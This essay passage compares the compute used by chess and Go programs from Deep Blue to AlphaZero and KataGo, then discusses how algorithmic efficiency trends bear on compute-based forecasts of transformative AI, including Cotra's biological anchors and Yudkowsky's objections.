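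By Moravec's figure, each of Deep Blue's 480 chess chips did the work of 6.25 billion instructions a second. A 100 MHz 486 had about as many transistors and ran 70 million, so designing a chip only for chess multiplied its output by about 90. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) suggests that a general-purpose machine may use ten times the resources of a specialized one. The factor for chess may be higher because chess suits custom circuits unusually well. It would be lower if a programmer found a way to play as well with less computation instead of copying the chip's work exactly.

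### From clock cycles to instructions

For Stockfish 8, the conversion starts from the speeds listed in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. Dividing each processor's clock rate by its search speed gives the number of clock cycles per position:

| Processor | Positions per second | Cycles per position |
|---|---|---|
| 386DX, 33 MHz | 1,000 | 33,000 |
| Pentium, 75 MHz | 6,200 | 12,000 |
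| Pentium III, 500 MHz | 127,000 | 3,900 |
| Athlon 64, 2.4 GHz | 777,000 | 3,100 |

Older processors need more cycles mainly because they take several cycles to finish an instruction. If the Athlon completed one or two instructions per cycle, Stockfish 8 used 3,000 to 6,000 instructions per position. At 5,000 instructions each, the 83,000 positions it needs for champion strength take about 4 × 10⁸ instructions.

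Hippke's 2020 experiment gives a much higher figure. A computer that runs at 68 MIPS for three minutes executes 12 billion instructions, or about 150,000 per position. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke put the error in his compute estimates at perhaps 20% and certainly less than 50%, yet the two experiments differ by a factor of about 30. If the 2020 figure applied to 22.5 seconds a move rather than three minutes, it would imply 18,000 instructions per position, which is closer to the benchmarks. Hippke later preferred counting positions, so 12 billion is best treated as an upper limit.

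The same method gives roughly 1,100 cycles, or perhaps 1,500 instructions, per position for Deep Fritz. Coding Horror's Core 2 Duo, with two cores at 2 to 3 GHz, searched 4.45 million positions a second on the Fritz benchmark.

Stockfish's neural network reduced the compute needed to play at champion strength if compute is measured in instructions, but not if it is measured in arithmetic operations. The first version with a network searched half as many positions a second as its predecessor, so it used about 10,000 instructions per position. At champion strength it would need around 24,000 positions per move, or 2.4 × 10⁸ instructions, somewhat fewer than Stockfish 8. But the network performs 36,000 small additions and multiplications per position, or about 9 × 10⁸ per move.

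### From peak rates to achieved rates

A chip's peak rate is its speed when every arithmetic unit is busy in every clock cycle. Real programs run slower because some units wait for data or for other parts of the machine. Deep Blue ran at a fifth of its chips' combined peak rate.

A first-generation TPU has a peak of about 92 trillion operations a second. In the 2017 match, each of AlphaZero's four TPUs evaluated 20,000 positions a second. At 3 billion operations per position, that is 60 trillion operations a second, or 65% of the peak. KataGo's 19-day run averaged about 46 trillion operations a second per V100, which is 37% of the card's peak of 125 trillion for this kind of arithmetic.

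The GPUs in the 2015 version of AlphaGo ran well below the peak speed of good GPUs of the time, which was several trillion FLOP per second. Each took 4.8 milliseconds to run a policy network of 2.8 billion FLOP, a rate of about 0.6 trillion per second. A GPU that evaluates few positions at once leaves most of its circuits idle.

DeepMind did not publish how many positions AlphaGo evaluated per second against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 48 TPUs had a combined peak of 4.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. If they achieved between 10% and 65% of that, they performed 4 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

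MoGo's peak of 15 trillion FLOP a second needs a different correction, because playing out random Go games takes mostly integer instructions. If each core could do four FLOP per cycle, the 800 cores together ran 3.8 trillion cycles a second and executed about as many instructions. MoGo therefore used about the same number of operations a second in 2008 as Deep Blue had in 1997, and still needed a nine-stone handicap to beat a professional.

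### The combined table

Rows marked "Limited" describe a program slowed down until it plays at about 2,850 Elo with three minutes a move, so the rate shown is the slowest that would reach that level. The ratings for AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero are on DeepMind's Go scale and are not comparable with the chess ratings.

| System | Operations per second | Operations per move | Likely range per move | Training operations | Strength |
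|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 3 × 10¹² | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 7 × 10¹³ – 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | None counted | About 2,850 |
| Deep Fritz, 2006 | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10¹² | 2 – 5 × 10¹² | None counted | 2,810–2,870 |
| Pocket Fritz 4, 2009 | 5 × 10⁸ | 10¹¹ | 2 × 10¹⁰ – 10¹¹ | None counted | Strong grandmaster or better |
| Stockfish 8, limited | 2 × 10⁶ | 4 × 10⁸ | 9 × 10⁷ – 1.2 × 10¹⁰ | None counted | 2,850 |
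| Stockfish with first network, limited | 10⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁸ | 5 × 10⁷ – 7 × 10⁹ | About 10¹⁶ | 2,850 |
| AlphaZero, 2017 match | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 1 – 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10²² | 100 above Stockfish 8 |
| AlphaZero, limited | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10¹² | 5 × 10¹¹ – 2 × 10¹³ | 10²² | 2,850 |
| DeepMind's chess transformer | Depends on the chip | 1.3 × 10¹² | 0.9 – 1.7 × 10¹² | 5 × 10²¹ | About 2,570 |
| MoGo, 2008 | 4 × 10¹² | 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10¹³ – 5 × 10¹⁴ | Little | Beat a professional with nine stones |
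| AlphaGo Fan, 2015 | 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 1 – 5 × 10¹⁴ | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, 2016 | 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁵ – 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | Not published | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 7 × 10¹⁴ | 0.4 – 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10²³ | 5,185 |
| KataGo, 2019 | 5 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹³ | 2 – 3 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10²¹ | Superhuman |

The figures per move assume three minutes for the Fritz programs, one minute for AlphaZero's match, half a minute for MoGo and five seconds for the three versions of AlphaGo. KataGo's figure is for 1,600 playouts. Training totals for AlphaGo Fan, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero, KataGo and the transformer are probably right to within a factor of two or three, because their network sizes and amounts of training are known.

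The compute needed for Stockfish's first network is harder to estimate. If each training label came from a search of 8,000 positions at 5,000 instructions per position, 100 million labels would take 4 × 10¹⁵ instructions and a billion would take 4 × 10¹⁶. The table uses 10¹⁶, which could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

The estimate for the limited version of AlphaZero is extrapolated from DeepMind's transformer tournament. With 400 playouts a move, AlphaZero finished 171 points above the transformer, which puts it at about 2,740. That was 693 points higher than with a single evaluation a move, a gain of 80 points per doubling of playouts. At that rate, the remaining 110 points would take 1.4 more doublings, for a total of about 1,050 playouts a move. An error of 200 points in the rating would change this estimate by a factor of almost six.

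### Deep Blue against Stockfish 8

The two programs are equally strong in this comparison, but the ratio of their compute ranges from 14 to more than a million, depending on the unit.

| Unit | Deep Blue | Stockfish 8 at 2,850, or a 100 MHz 486 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions per move | 5.4 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10⁸ | 1.3 million |
| Positions per move | 36 billion | 83,000 | 430,000 |
| MIPS, counting the chess chips | 3 million | 70 | 43,000 |
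| Transistors × clock rate | 7 × 10¹⁶ | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 450 |
| FLOP a second against instructions a second | 11.4 billion | 70 million | 160 |
| MIPS, without the chess chips | 1,000 | 70 | 14 |

The first two rows measure what each program did to choose a move. The ratio is larger in instructions than in positions because Deep Blue's chips did about three times as much work on each position as Stockfish 8 did. The ratio in the third row is smaller because it counts a whole 486 for Stockfish 8, although a much slower computer would be enough, judging by the position counts.

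Srdja Matovic compares engines by the number of transistors multiplied by the clock rate, a unit he links to in *The future of computer chess*. This measures how much hardware a machine has, regardless of what the hardware does. By this measure, the total for Deep Blue's 30 general-purpose processors was three times that for its 480 chess chips, although the chips searched more than 99% of the positions. The ratio of 450 therefore compares the two machines' hardware fairly, but not their chess calculations.

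The last two rows leave out the chess chips. The 30 general-purpose processors ran at 120 MHz, for a total of 3.6 billion clock cycles a second. IBM's figure of 11.38 billion FLOP a second works out at 3.2 FLOP per cycle, which the processors could have achieved without the chess chips. *Deep Blue (chess computer)* says the machine ranked 259th on the June 1997 list of the world's fastest supercomputers. That list ranks machines by how fast they solve systems of linear equations, which the chess chips could not do. Moravec's estimate of a thousand MIPS for the general-purpose part looks too low, given the processors' 3.6 billion cycles a second.

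Allowing for the errors in both programs' figures, the ratio in instructions is between about 6,000 and 16 million. Even 6,000 is far too large to come from misaligned rating scales or a bad conversion. Full-strength programs show the same pattern. Stockfish 14 was rated 3,745 on the CCRL blitz list described in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, while searching 36.8 million positions a move, about a thousandth as many as Deep Blue.

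### Why 7,500 is a count of processors

Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo had 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue. This estimate depends on counting each of AlphaGo's 2,248 chips as 16 processors and treating each processor as 100 times better than one of Deep Blue's.

Deep Blue had 16 separate chess chips in each of its 30 workstations. The factor of 16 comes from describing the machine as 30 chips containing 480 processors, so it gives no reason to count a modern CPU, GPU or TPU as 16 processors. AlphaGo had 4.4 times as many chips as Deep Blue. If each of the 65,000 multiplying units in a TPU counts as a processor, AlphaGo's 48 TPUs alone had 6,500 times as many processors as Deep Blue, before allowing for better chips.

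The factor of 100 is also doubtful. Ordinary processors became much faster between 1997 and 2016, but each of Deep Blue's specialized chess chips already did the equivalent of 6.25 billion instructions a second, which made it about as fast at its own task as a single processor core of 2016.

AlphaGo's TPUs performed 150 to 1,000 times as many operations a second as Deep Blue, using Moravec's estimate of Deep Blue's speed, or 50 to 7,000 times as many using Hsu's full range. A figure of 7,500 is therefore about the highest ratio the hardware supports. It also compares programs for two different games, so it doesn't measure how much compute either method saved.

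### The change at each shift

If training takes *T* operations, choosing a move takes *P*, and the program makes *m* moves in each of *G* games, each move accounts for

*P* + *T* / (*mG*)

operations. The table below assumes 40 moves a game in chess and 100 in Go. Each row compares two programs at roughly equal strength, which means champion strength for the first three, the transformer's level for the fourth and professional strength for the Go programs.

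| Shift | Playing compute alone | Training compute alone | Total per move, 1 game | Total per move, 1 million games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue to Stockfish 8 | 1.3 million times less | None in either | 1.3 million times less | 1.3 million times less |
| Stockfish 8 to its first network | 1.7 times less | From none to 10¹⁶ | 600,000 times more | About the same |
| Stockfish 8 to AlphaZero | 8,000 times more | From none to 10²² | 6 × 10¹¹ times more | 600,000 times more |
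| AlphaZero to the transformer | 5 times more | 2 times less | 2 times less | 2 times less |
| Crazy Stone to AlphaGo Fan | About 6 times less | From little to 8 × 10¹⁹ | About 250 times more | About 6 times less |
| AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 15,000 times less | 4,000 times more | 4,000 times more | 6 times more |
| AlphaGo Fan to KataGo after two days | 150 times less | 2 times less | 2 times less | 130 times less |

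Crazy Stone never reached AlphaGo Fan's strength, so its row is an estimate based on an assumed gain of 100 Elo points per doubling of compute. On 32 CPUs it was 1,215 points weaker than AlphaGo Fan, so it would need about 4,500 times as much compute to catch up. Monte Carlo programs gained less from each doubling at high playout counts, so the true saving in compute was probably more than sixfold.

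The move from Deep Blue to Stockfish 8 is the largest reduction in compute in the table. The reduction is the same however many games the programs play, because this count includes no training compute for either. AlphaZero needs more operations than Stockfish 8 both to train and to play chess, so its total would stay higher over any number of games. Even at the low end of AlphaZero's range and the high end of Stockfish 8's, AlphaZero uses about 45 times as much compute to play. That difference would nearly disappear only if one also counted 32 of AlphaZero's small multiplications as a single instruction.

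AlphaZero needs about 170 times fewer operations per move than Deep Blue at champion strength, and these savings would offset the compute used to train it after about 460,000 games. Deep Blue's figure is uncertain, so the break-even point could be anywhere from 170,000 to 3.5 million games. It is therefore unclear which system would have used less compute in total after a million games.

In Go, the trade between training and play is clearer. AlphaGo Zero's network without search used 15,000 times less compute per move than AlphaGo Fan, or at least 3,000 times less if Fan's GPUs were mostly idle. Its training took 4,000 times as much compute, so it would have to play about six million games before the savings in play made up for the extra training. Both factors are much larger than their errors. KataGo's two-day network used less compute than Fan for both training and play. The saving in play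 is at least 30 times, but the twofold saving in training is within the error.

The compute savings from Stockfish's first network and from the transformer's shorter training are also too small to trust. Training the network took 10¹⁶ operations, and it would save that many after about 1.5 million games, but only if it really reduces the compute needed at champion strength by a factor of 1.7.

The comparison between Stockfish and AlphaZero also depends on what counts as training. Stockfish's volunteers used at least 10²⁰ instructions in one year to test changes for version 15. Spread over a million games, that is 2.5 × 10¹² instructions per move, 6,000 times what Stockfish 8 uses to choose a move. If we counted that much testing as training for Stockfish 8, AlphaZero's total over a million games would be about 100 times larger than Stockfish 8's, instead of 600,000 times. Version 8 came out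 years earlier and had less testing, so the true ratio is between these two.

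## Whether the record helps forecast the compute for transformative AI

One way to forecast when AI will transform society is to estimate how much compute that would take and when developers will be able to afford it. The best-known forecast of this kind is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), which Cotra wrote while working at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Her forecast drew on chess and Go through Grace's survey of algorithmic progress, and both sides in the dispute that followed used games as evidence.

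### From a brain to a date

Cotra starts from her central estimate of the human brain's computation and assumes that a transformative model would need ten times as much, or about 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second" (a second of work at human speed). She then derives a size of about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses, from the ratio of computation to parameters in the large networks of 2020. She notes that this ratio is only a rough regularity, and cites Deep Blue as a program that did a lot of computing with few learned parameters.

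Training the model then takes

*F* × *H* × *KP*^*α*

Cotra estimates that training takes about *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^*α* FLOP. *F* is the FLOP per subjective second, *P* is the number of parameters, and *K* and *α* set how training data grows with network size. *H* is the effective horizon, which is roughly how long the model must act before it gets useful feedback. Cotra thinks *H* could plausibly be anywhere from one second to several years, so her median estimates run from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, the lower figure corresponds to about 30 million years of experience.

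She combines these estimates with others based on a human lifetime, the genome and evolution. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, she gives the estimates together 90% of the weight and leaves 10% for the possibility that they are all much too low.

These are the requirements with the methods of 2020. To allow for better methods, Cotra lets them fall at a steady rate. If a task takes *R* operations today and the requirement halves every *h* years, it will take

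*R* × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

operations after *t* years. The forecast date is when this falling requirement meets the rising amount of compute that developers can afford.

Cotra assumed that the compute needed to train a transformative model would halve every two to three years. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) quotes her reasons. The compute needed to match the image classifier AlexNet had halved every 16 months, and Christiano, who advised her, thought progress in Grace's six fields was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers in those fields could work directly towards a simple benchmark, whereas a transformative model might need progress on several problems at once. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the forecast than on any other.

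Halving the compute requirement every two and a half years reduces it about 4,000 times over 30 years, while halving it every 16 months reduces it about six million times. *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's earlier summary, gives Cotra's result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued that nobody can learn much about dates from such estimates. The essay is a dialogue in which he wrote his opponents' lines himself. In his view, the date depends on how much compute is available, how much researchers know, and how much compute they need at each level of knowledge, and forecasters can extrapolate only the first. Forecasters who project a steady halving time assume that researchers will keep using the same methods with less compute, but he expects researchers to switch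 to methods that use compute differently.

In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI for around 2010 by comparing the brain's speed, which he put at 10¹³ operations a second, with that of future supercomputers. He left out training because AI programs of the time hardly used any. For chess, one of his examples, programmers wrote a tree search and ran it.

The later record supports Yudkowsky on this point. AlphaZero's training took as many operations as it would need to choose about 700,000 moves at the speed of its 2017 match. A forecaster extrapolating from Deep Blue alone would have had no reason to include this training compute.

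Yudkowsky also tests the halving time with two of its implications, both of which he considers implausible. If the halving time is right, he argues, developers could have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about twice the compute and methods from before 2017. They could also have reached professional strength in Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute and methods from 2006.

The Go test is less decisive than he suggests. Crazy Stone used MCTS, a search method from 2006, though its programmer had refined it since. If each doubling of compute added 100 Elo points, Crazy Stone could have matched the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui with about six times that version's playing compute. If each doubling added only 50 points in such long searches, it would have needed about 27,000 times AlphaGo's compute. Nobody has measured the gain at that scale. For the hand-written programs that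 preceded MCTS, perhaps no practical amount of compute would have been enough.

### The replies

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, accepts most of the specific weaknesses that critics have raised but still finds the method useful for setting bounds on the date. He reasons that if present methods would work with 10³⁵ FLOP, a better method can only bring the date forward. Yudkowsky anticipated this argument in his dialogue, objecting that the bound holds only if present methods keep improving with scale. He suspected that models like GPT-3 would stop improving at around the level he expected of GPT-4.

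An upper bound on the compute needed held for chess but would have been useless for Go. Hsu's team, which built Deep Blue, worked out the search speed they needed from how much each extra ply of search improved play, and a somewhat faster machine beat Kasparov. Stockfish 8 later needed to search far fewer positions, so the team's figure was well above the minimum. The team had evidence that more compute would keep improving their program. Go programmers had no such evidence before 2006, so they could not have made the same calculation.

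Christiano's chess comparison is also relevant to the objection. He found a 50-fold saving at the level of the 1995 computer championship, which is large but far from enough to make a compute estimate meaningless. He added that the ratio would be much more extreme for Deep Blue.

Other participants in the online debate interpreted the chess record differently. One argued that new algorithms do poorly on old hardware, which would support Christiano's view that programmers mostly adapt their software to bigger computers. Another replied that modern Stockfish beats old programs on equal hardware, even on old computers, as long as they have enough memory to load it.

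A third participant suggested a formula for the relation between the two. Suppose that playing strength is

ln(ln *C*) + *t*,

where *C* is compute and *t* is time, in suitable units, and that compute grows as *e*^*t*. Strength is then ln *t* + *t*, and it rises at a rate of

1/*t* + 1.

The first term comes from hardware and the second from software. Hardware contributes more until *t* = 1, and software contributes more from then on. The formula is only a guess based on how Hippke's graphs look, but it shows how software's share can grow even when programmers improve their methods at a constant rate. A forecaster who measured the share early and assumed it was fixed would underestimate software's later contribution.

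Alexander writes that as of 2026 no new method has made Cotra's framework obsolete, and that performance has mostly continued to improve predictably with compute. He says a different argument of Yudkowsky's has held up better. Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did because he thought either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better in the meantime.

### Extending the Go trend from 2013

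A forecaster might expect a trend to break when the method behind it changes. We can test this with Go, because in 2013 Grace published an estimate that programs were improving by one rank a year, and three years later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol with a new method. The date predicted from her estimate for a program to catch up with the champion depends on how far behind the programs were at the start.

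| Starting point | Gap in ranks | Date at one rank a year |
|---|---|---|
| Four-stone handicap against top professionals, 2013 | 4 | 2017 |
| The same, if the champion is one rank above those professionals | 5 | 2018 |
| Four-stone handicap, counted from early 2015 | 4 | 2019 |
| Crazy Stone's rating in DeepMind's tests, 2015 | 7 | 2022 |

The last row is based on the gap of about 1,570 Elo points between Crazy Stone and Lee Sedol on DeepMind's scale, converted at 226 points per rank. In the other rows, one handicap stone counts as one rank.

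The trend from 2013 gives a date one or two years late, which is a good result for a forecast made without considering the method. But Go programs made almost no progress against professionals between 2012 and early 2015, then closed the whole gap in about a year. Anyone updating the forecast in early 2015 would have moved the date later, just before the breakthrough. On a single machine, AlphaGo was 961 points stronger than Crazy Stone, about four years' progress at the old rate.

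The trend predicts a date but not an amount of compute. In 2013, a forecaster could have estimated the compute by asking how much faster Zen's computer would need to be for the program to gain four ranks. Four ranks are worth 590 to 900 points by the KGS conversion. If each doubling of speed adds 100 points, Zen would have needed 60 to 530 times its two dozen cores, or roughly 1,400 to 13,000 cores. At three to six billion instructions a second per core, even the largest of these machines would have performed fewer than 10¹⁴ operations a second, whereas AlphaGo used about 10¹⁵ against Lee Sedol.

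The first program to beat a Go champion probably used at least as much compute as a simple extrapolation of the old method would have given. The new method mattered because it kept getting stronger with more compute after the old one had stopped improving.

### Whether other fields behave like games

Christiano chose chess because it has a long record and a stable measure, which are rare. In image recognition, researchers have moved on to harder tests as programs mastered the old ones. Some other fields have improved at similar rates. A reader responding to Grace pointed out that on one benchmark, Chrome in 2012 ran JavaScript 134 times faster than an early version of Firefox from 2002 on the same hardware.

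| Task | Period | Reduction in compute or time | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess at the strength of Fritz in 1995 | 1995–2016 | 50 times | 45 months |
| Chess, Deep Blue to Stockfish 8 | 1997–2016 | 1.3 million times | 11 months |
| Chess, Stockfish 3 to Stockfish 13 | 2013–2021 | 32 times | 19 months |
| Go training, AlphaGo Zero to KataGo | 2017–2019 | 12 times | 6 months |
| Matching AlexNet | 2012–2019 | 44 times | 16 months |
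| Running JavaScript | 2002–2012 | 134 times | 17 months |

The agreement is only rough, since chess alone gives halving times from 11 to 45 months, depending on which programs are compared and at what playing strength. Grace also reports slower progress in some fields. In competitions for programs that solve logic problems, performance rose by only 5% to 15% a year, a rate that doubles it every 5 to 14 years.

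One critic of Christiano's chess project argued that people choose chess because its progress was slow and steady, and so leave out fields where a single discovery brought a sudden, huge improvement. The critic mentioned problems where one paper had reduced the compute needed by 20 orders of magnitude. Another reader of Grace's survey gave an example of that size from a field that develops ways to check a computer's work without repeating it.

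Christiano replied that he knew of very few such cases in problems that people already cared about, since researchers usually find the big improvements before a problem matters. He also thought that machine learning, like chess programming, advances through many small tricks, and that someone who studies several fields will forecast better than someone who dismisses them all as different. His reply is reasonable for a field where many people already work, but weaker for abilities that no AI system has yet, because nobody knows whether the big improvements in those have already happened.

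A more serious problem is that games are easier to search and learn from than many real-world tasks. A chess program has complete information about the position and the exact effect of each move, so it can test a plan by searching. Much of the reduction in compute between Deep Blue and Stockfish came from skipping branches of that search, and a program that runs a business or a laboratory has no such tree to prune. Games also let a program generate its own training data quickly. At 40 milliseconds a move, AlphaZero finished a training game in about four seconds, and the result was certain. In Cotra's terms, its horizon was very short, while a research project may take months to show whether it was worth doing.

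Some of the techniques that reduced the compute needed to train KataGo should carry over, but mainly to other games that take little compute to simulate. The record is therefore better evidence about how progress varies with the level of performance than about how fast progress will be in another field.

### Language models and scale

Cotra expected her adjustment for narrow tasks to make the forecast more realistic, but language models improved much faster than she assumed. Alexander cites John Crox's comparison of her model with Epoch AI's data. Each FLOP became about 1.3 times as useful every year in Cotra's model, compared with 3 times in Epoch's data. When growth in hardware and spending is included, effective training compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, instead of the 3.6 in Cotra's model.

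Suppose that the requirement was 12 orders of magnitude above what developers could afford in 2020, and that both rates stayed constant. Developers would close the gap in about 22 years at 3.6 times a year and 12 years at 10.7. Correcting only the progress in methods would give 13 years. When Crox put Epoch's figures into an updated version of the model, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. The forecast is therefore sensitive to these figures, but nobody can yet check the date.

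Alexander attributes the error to the choice of task. Matching AlexNet was easy by later standards, and researchers had already found the simple ways to save compute, whereas progress was faster at the frontier. Similarly, in chess, Stockfish's first neural network saved much more compute at full strength than at champion strength.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found the same kind of dependence on scale in language models. It compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes the results in terms of compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method reduces the training compute needed for a given level of performance. The transformer's gain was about 6 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28 times at 10¹⁷, roughly doubling with each tenfold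 increase in compute. Extrapolating gives a gain of 91 times at the scale of the first transformer in 2017.

These figures support Yudkowsky's view on GPT-2. If they are right, developers using the older networks would have needed far more than twice the compute to match the model.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total efficiency gain of 21,400 times from 2017 to 2025 at the growing scale of the largest training runs, but only 155 times at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP. At those rates, the compute needed for a given performance halves about every 7 and 13 months, respectively. Most of the difference came from using the same few discoveries in bigger training runs, above all the transformer and a better balance between network size and training data, rather than from researchers discovering improvements twice as fast.

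Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports a similar division from experiments with a small version of GPT-2. Three improvements that work at any scale together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. Josephson estimates that the transformer's gain is 10 to 50 times at large scale, and that scale-dependent improvements account for perhaps 99% of the total gain.

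The parallel with chess is close but not exact. The chess figures mostly cover the compute used to choose a move, while the language-model figures cover training. Part of the pattern in chess also arises because each doubling of compute adds less strength at higher ratings.

The evidence for language models is also weaker than the precise totals suggest. In a 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI notes that Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments only up to 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated to 10²³. They also did not test better training data, which may explain much of the progress, or the later training stages that produce reasoning models. Estimates of the annual gain in other studies range from 1.1 to 300 times. The newsletter's best guess is about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50.

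Forethought thinks Gundlach and colleagues may even have understated the role of scale. They counted mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, as a twofold gain at any scale. But two other studies found sevenfold and twentyfold gains that grew with compute.

### What a forecaster should change

A forecaster should use a wide range of halving times instead of a single one. Over ten years, a compute requirement that halves every 30 months falls by a factor of 16, one that halves every 13 months by a factor of about 600, and one that halves every 7 months by a factor of about 145,000. Alexander cites Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, who warned that Cotra's model was overconfident because it treated such rates as fixed numbers.

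The rate should also depend on how fast training compute grows. If developers keep building larger systems, the faster figures are a reasonable starting point. If governments limit the size of training runs, progress should be slower, perhaps much slower than one halving every 13 months, because most of the gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP came from the single change to transformers. Forethought adds that larger runs could reveal new methods that do not work at today's scale, so future progress may be faster than past rates as well as slower.

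Before extrapolating a method, a forecaster should check whether it still improves with more compute when the software stays the same. Deep Blue's makers could run this check, and the flattening results of Monte Carlo Go programs were a warning. If the gains are shrinking, the forecast should rely less on the current method and give more weight to the possibility of a new one. Go changed methods twice in about ten years, so a 30-year forecast should not assume that today's methods will last.

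Forecasting when a system will first reach a given level is different from forecasting what that level will cost later. The millionfold saving in compute shown by Stockfish 8 came after Deep Blue's victory. A forecast of the first system should count only the savings likely to come before it arrives. Later savings help predict how soon many others could afford the same ability.

The compute a system needs also depends on whether it learned from one that used more. Epoch's newsletter cites DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Stockfish's later networks similarly learned from Leela. The first developer to reach a new level of capability has no such teacher, so a forecast of when that level will first be reached should either exclude these systems from the efficiency trend or include their teachers' training compute.
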